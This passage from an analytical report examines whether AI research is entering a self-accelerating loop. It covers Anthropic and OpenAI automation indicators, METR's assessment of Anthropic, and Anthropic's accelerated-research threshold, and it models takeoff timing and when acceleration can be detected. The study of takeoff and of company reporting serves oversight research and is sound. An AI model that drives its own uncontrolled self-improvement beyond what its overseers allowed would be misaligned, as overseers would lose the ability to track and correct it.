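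Ho has argued that training compute grew little in the past year. If so, the threshold was close to 8% and the reported uplift was just above it. Better data on the training compute of recent models could therefore change whether the uplift exceeds the threshold, even though compute is supposed to be the well-measured input.

The original calibration mixes periods and definitions. The 3x efficiency estimate covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, but the index also reflects gains from reasoning and other post-training. The staff growth estimate covers 2022 to 2025. The 4x uplift is for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the gap to Opus 4.8. Each estimate may be reasonable for its own purpose, but their product does not describe any company in any year.

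It also matters whether η is rising, because the condition depends on what the next point adds, not on the average of the last 16. Cunningham and colleagues think there is ample evidence that it is. Anthropic's surveys gave uplifts of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. If the index rose at its usual 15 points a year between the surveys, the return was 13% a point, close to the threshold. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, uses Anthropic's graph to estimate a jump of about 8 points in the last two of those months. With that jump included, the index rose about 14 points and the return was 8% a point, no higher than the average.

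### Automation indicators from Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Most of these come from Anthropic, and Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

| Indicator | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic: research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
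| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8x | 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: how often AI beat people at research decisions | 50% to 64% | 2025 models to April 2026 |
| OpenAI: share of research compute used for AI coding | 100x | Six months to July 2026 |

The trend is clear, but none of these figures measures η, the gain in research effort per point of capability. Some of the change may come from people learning to use the models, or from companies providing more compute. The OpenAI figure has no published starting point. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, and it could still be small.

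The code figures are the hardest to interpret, for a reason given in a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR. If engineers spent half their time on other work, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write code they would once have skipped. Some of this extra code may be useful, such as quick tests of more ideas, but it is probably worth less per line than the code they wrote before.

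The 26% figure is closer to the input the models require. Under Davidson's formulas, automating 26% of tasks multiplies output by 1.4 to 2.5. This calculation is valid only if the 26% refers to work that people would otherwise have done, because cheap AI labour is also used for work that no one would have paid a person to do.

Adding more AI agents may speed up research only a little. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run.

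Neither company says it has automated its research completely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of several of these indicators, says the company has not reached the point where an AI can design its own successor and does not consider it inevitable. OpenAI published its own account in September, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company admitted it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

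### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access to data that outside economists lack. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR's researchers in while preparing to sell shares to the public. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

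METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

| Version of the estimate | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
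| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. He thinks that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

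The estimate also depends on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had compared growth before and after different models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86x. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, one release later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28x. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes both results. The 4.28x figure is based on such a short period that one strong model could produce it.

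METR cautiously guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is now 1.9 times its old level, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.72 times, which matches the 1.7x that the AI Futures Project used in its November revision. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

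METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore an expert judgement that nobody outside can reproduce. It is still better evidence than employees' estimates of their own productivity, because METR also saw data on the company's other inputs.

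### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research. The company based this conclusion on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Zinner (2026) explains the threshold in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Under Anthropic's safety policy, one way to meet it is to build a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to this. The other way is for the company to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. This counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

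It makes sense for a safety policy to take expectations into account. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the prospectus that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But forecasters can learn little from the determination, because Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the material it redacted from METR's assessment includes its forecasts for future models.

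Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. In August, it reported an acceleration of less than 2x. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97x from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. By November, Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had crossed it. The error range of 1.3x to 3x makes it hard to tell whether the acceleration had reached 2x.

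### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast, while Cunningham and colleagues' is met when progress would keep speeding up with outside inputs held fixed. Anthropic's staff and compute are still growing, so its data cannot directly show whether the second threshold has been met.

A loop below the threshold can still double the rate of progress. Let P be the product of the three elasticities. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows

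1 / (1 − P)

times as fast as it would without the loop, because each gain produces a further gain of P, then P², and so on. At a P of 0.5, efficiency growth doubles and then stays at the new rate. The 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' calibration would raise it 2.3-fold. If better methods had been responsible for half of all capability growth and compute growth stayed the same, they would have to contribute three times as much to double the total, which takes a P of about 0.67. These figures describe growth after it has settled, and a loop still gathering speed could have a higher P. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop on either side of the threshold.

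Progress has also nearly doubled in speed before. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also fitted several kinds of curve to four capability measures, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed it to reasoning models. AI was doing little of the companies' research in 2024, so a new method can produce a speed-up as large as METR's without AI accelerating its own research.

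AI can also cause a speed-up that soon ends. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises that only to 1.98. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other step. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, so it may partly reflect such a spurt.

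Cunningham and colleagues also question whether a fixed stock of chips would hold progress back as much as Gundlach's results on scale suggest. Researchers may have invented methods that work well in larger training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, so the historical pattern may not continue.

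### The data that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues regard tracking the three-elasticity product, and extrapolating when it might cross 1, as arguably the most important measurement for this question. They ask AI companies for data that they think companies could feasibly share:

| Quantity | Problem with current data | Data requested |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain | Training compute of new models, including post-training, and efficiency at several scales |
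| Growth of research effort | Headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and figures for running AI researchers are missing | Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, year by year |
| Total research spending | No existing price index fits, because compute gets cheaper and wages do not | Annual spending, with a price index made by the company |
| Response of research effort to capability | Uplift studies do not measure the gain from a more capable model | A randomised trial of more and less capable models |
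| Ease of replacing compute with labour | The one study of AI companies is inconclusive | Projects with randomly assigned amounts of each |

The last experiment would be expensive, so they suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Asking them would cost almost nothing, but their answers would have the same weaknesses as staff estimates of uplift.

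Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to give standard reports to officials and outside auditors. These would include the fraction of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of efficiency gains. Existing rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify which indicators to report. Keeping the reports confidential might also address Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, since competitors would not see them.

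A trial of model capability might be the most useful of these measurements. Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would require many researchers, because the trial would have to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain. If the two models were ten points apart, the same returns per point would make research 2.4 or 4.7 times as productive, respectively, and researchers could distinguish those results with even a fairly small trial.

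## October 2026: what stays uncertain when the parameters are known

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that put infinite growth on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their subject was world population. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates covering nearly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99.

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the date. The curve's growth rate is almost proportional to N, so it follows the feedback equation with λ − β close to 1. The curve gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, close to the true figure of about 3 billion, and 179 billion for late 2025.

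Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out (Shendruk 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). Yet the paper's formula kept roughly matching the total population for decades. A historian interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026) thinks it began to fail only around 1993. By then the growth rate had been falling for more than twenty years. A curve that matches the latest totals is therefore weak evidence that the process behind them still works the same way.

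The fitted date had an error range of plus or minus 5.5 years, which covered uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not the possibility that people would choose to have fewer children. Von Foerster chose the exact day, 13 November, as a joke because it was his birthday. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him and says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to extrapolate from a fixed model.

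Forecasts of an AI takeoff use the same family of curves, so they can fail in the same way. Even if the equation is right and the forecaster knows every parameter exactly, the date is still uncertain, because researchers don't make discoveries on a schedule. Li and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty this adds.

### Improvements that arrive at random

In the standard feedback equation, efficiency A rises smoothly. Li and colleagues replace the smooth rise with separate improvements, each of which multiplies A by 1 + h. If h is 0.1, every improvement is worth 10%. The rate at which improvements arrive is proportional to A^ε, where

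ε = λ − β = β(r − 1).

The waiting times are exponentially distributed, like the times between clicks of a Geiger counter. The chance that the next improvement comes tomorrow does not depend on how long researchers have waited.

Each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε. The logarithm of this factor is

ℓ = ε ln(1 + h),

so if the first wait averages w, the second averages w e^(−ℓ), the third w e^(−2ℓ), and so on. When r is above 1, ℓ is positive and the waits shrink fast enough to have a finite sum:

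average time to infinity = w / (1 − e^(−ℓ)).

When r is 1 or less, the waits between improvements don't get shorter, so infinitely many of them take infinite time. Chance changes the date of takeoff but leaves the threshold at r = 1. This holds even if the improvements differ in size, as long as the sizes are positive and drawn independently from one distribution.

For illustration, Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so ε is 0.39. They start with a growth rate of 0.154 a month, at which efficiency would double in 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. The smooth equation then reaches infinity after

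1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

This differs from the result of Chan and colleagues, whose model uses the same λ and β but takes 17 months just to make progress ten times faster, because the two papers define "doubling time" differently. In Chan and colleagues' model the first doubling takes 4.5 months, while in Li and colleagues' it takes only 3.9 because growth speeds up during the doubling. If Li and colleagues' first doubling also took 4.5 months, their model would reach infinity after 19.0 months.

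With random improvements, the single date becomes a distribution. The table gives times in months, all with the same initial growth rate:

| Size of each improvement | Average | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Short and long waits for improvements mostly cancel out when progress comes in many small steps, but a single wait can decide the outcome when there are only a few large ones. With tenfold improvements, the first wait averages 15 months, more than half the total, so luck in that wait can bring the date much closer or delay it by years.

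The timing is also most predictable when all improvements are the same size. Mixing small improvements with rare large ones widens the spread, even if the average time stays the same. In one such mixture that Li and colleagues solve exactly, the standard deviation is up to about 40% larger.

Nobody has measured h for AI research. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they studied to two changes, which suggests large steps, but much of the work on training data probably proceeds in small ones. The choice of unit is also somewhat constrained, because if ten small improvements are counted as one step, the waiting time for that step isn't exponentially distributed and the formulas no longer apply exactly.

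Chance can matter about as much as disagreement over r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. With β at 1.01, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 32 months if r is 1.2 and after 7 months if r is 1.9. Chance alone produces a similar range when each improvement is a doubling, even if r is known exactly. With 10% improvements, uncertainty about r matters far more than chance. Li and colleagues warn that all these dates illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

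### Why the forecast doesn't sharpen

In this model, the forecast range narrows in months as the event approaches, but it stays just as wide relative to the time remaining.

The reason is that each improvement leaves the process in the same situation as before, only faster. All future waits shrink by the same factor, so the remaining time is a sped-up copy of the original. If T is the date of infinity and w(t) is the average wait for the next improvement at time t, then

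(T − t) / w(t)

has the same probability distribution at every t before T. The standard deviation of the remaining time, divided by its average, is always

√[(1 − e^(−ℓ)) / (1 + e^(−ℓ))].

For 10% improvements this is 14%, and for doublings it is 37%.

When each improvement is a doubling, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. That range is 2.1 to 7.1 months if a doubling is expected to take a month, and shrinks to 2.1 to 7.1 weeks once a doubling is expected to take a week. The upper end is always 3.3 times the lower end.

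Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of being ready in time. It has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 12/2.148, or 5.6 months. In the illustration, doublings take 4.5 months at the start, so the government would already be late. A plan based on this model should therefore be tied to the current pace of progress instead of a calendar date.

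The result assumes that the forecaster knows the parameters. A real forecaster could still learn about r along the way, which would narrow the range. The result also depends on exponential waiting times. If improvements came at regular intervals, a long wait would be a sign that the next one was close.

### The long tail

If r is known to be 1.39 and improvements are doubling-sized, the chance of waiting more than ten years is less than one in a billion. Li and colleagues put that chance at 7.4%, almost all of which therefore comes from the uncertainty they assumed about r.

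The long waits come from values of r just above 1. In the smooth equation T = 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate, so a wait longer than t requires ε to be between 0 and 1/(gt). For large t this is a narrow strip next to zero, and its probability is roughly its width times the height of the probability density there. If f(0) is that height and p is the probability that ε is positive, then

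P(T > t) ≈ C/t, with C = f(0) / (g p).

Random arrivals do not change this limit. In the illustration, C is 8.67 months, so the formula gives a 7.2% chance of waiting more than ten years, which is close to the exact figure.

This tail makes the average wait infinite. Waits between 10 and 100 years contribute C ln 10, or about 20 months, to the average. Waits between 100 and 1,000 years contribute another 20 months, as does every further factor of ten. A forecaster who stops the simulation in 2100 will get a finite average, but it will depend on the year chosen. The median is safer to report because it hardly depends on the tail.

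### How many improvements it takes to detect acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could tell an accelerating process from steady exponential growth. They make the task as easy as they can. The observer sees every improvement and its exact date. The observer also knows the initial arrival rate and how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth were accelerating. Acceleration, if there is any, begins with the first improvement. After n improvements, the observer decides once whether the process is accelerating.

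The evidence is weak at first because the early waits are almost the same in both cases. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate differs by kℓ. A single exponential wait is about as variable as it is long, so for small ℓ it contributes roughly (kℓ)² of evidence. Adding these up gives

ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ ℓ²n³/3.

The square root of this sum is the distance between the two hypotheses in standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between them must be z standard deviations from each, where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Setting half the distance equal to z gives ℓ²n³ = 12z², or

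n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3).

For 10% improvements, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372. The first factor is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. The exact calculation gives 30. At that point the observer has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration.

The next table applies the exact calculation to the other step sizes, again with times in months:

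| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Each small improvement gives little information, but there are so many of them that the observer can decide with more than half the time left. When improvements are large, the observer can decide only when it is almost too late to use the answer. Even in the 10% case, by the time the observer can decide, improvements are arriving about three times as fast as at the start.

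An acceleration close to the threshold takes longer to detect. At r = 1.1, the formula gives about 70 improvements of 10%. These would take 32 months on average, though about as much time would still remain. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none.

Real observers have a harder job. They don't know the baseline rate exactly, and Li and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that this raises the number of improvements needed by a factor of 1.59. For 10% improvements, they would need about 45, with only three months left on average. They also don't know when an acceleration might have begun, and if they repeat the test after every improvement, they have more chances of a false alarm.

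Above all, outsiders can't see individual improvements. They see only new models, each of which combines many changes, and the figures companies publish. OpenAI, for example, measured 3.1 workdays of AI-agent running time for every human workday by mid-August 2026. That shows heavy use of AI, but it measures neither the number of useful improvements nor r. Counts of finished work can also include flawed results. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and three had to be withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

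Grouping the same improvements into fewer observations can never make the test more accurate. An investigator inside a company might still do better than the formula suggests by using other information, such as how research staff and compute have grown.

### Time between rounds

The results so far ignore the time a company needs to train and deploy each new model. Li and colleagues represent it with a fixed delay D in the smooth equation:

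dA/dt = A(t)^(1−β) [k A(t − D)]^λ.

The size of the automated workforce depends on efficiency D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on efficiency now. Writing B for A^β simplifies this to

dB/dt = βk^λ B(t − D)^r.

During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on values from before the start. Those values are finite, so B can grow by only a finite amount. The same argument then applies to each later period of D months, so B never becomes infinite at a finite date, however large r is. Li and colleagues prove the same result for random improvements.

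Growth can still be extremely fast without the infinity. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in every period of length D. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a gain of 10 OOMs would become 20 in about half a year if nothing else slowed growth.

The delay also matters long before that. With the same illustrative values, efficiency grows 26-fold in the first 12 months if there is no delay, but takes about 21 months to grow that much if there is a three-month delay and efficiency is flat before the start.

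The proof requires all of AI's help to pass through the delay. Some improvements need no new training run, such as better scaffolding, and a company could use those almost at once. Ord covers this possibility by letting the delay change. He calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If round n takes Tₙ, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

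has a finite sum. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where it does. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series ends after four years.

Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total. Times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have a sum that grows without limit, but shrinking only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, makes the total finite. The gain from each round matters surprisingly little. Adding the same fixed amount each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, and otherwise no finite gain per round is enough.

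Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly because this changes so little of the system. The AI Futures Project's August model, which simulates training runs, includes a delay of this kind.

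He thinks an explosion would plausibly have several phases. Growth would first be faster than exponential, as automation shortened each round. Once the rounds were as short as they could be, growth would be exponential but still very fast, and it would finally level off near some limit. A curve fitted during the first phase would fail in the second, much as von Foerster's did when birth rates fell.

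Measurements during the first phase couldn't show where it would end. Suppose an AI capability measure grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It outgrows any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord therefore treats a measured feedback strength above the threshold as only limited evidence of an explosion. He would also track how that strength is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

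How fast growth gets matters more for safety than whether it would ever reach infinity. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into every year.
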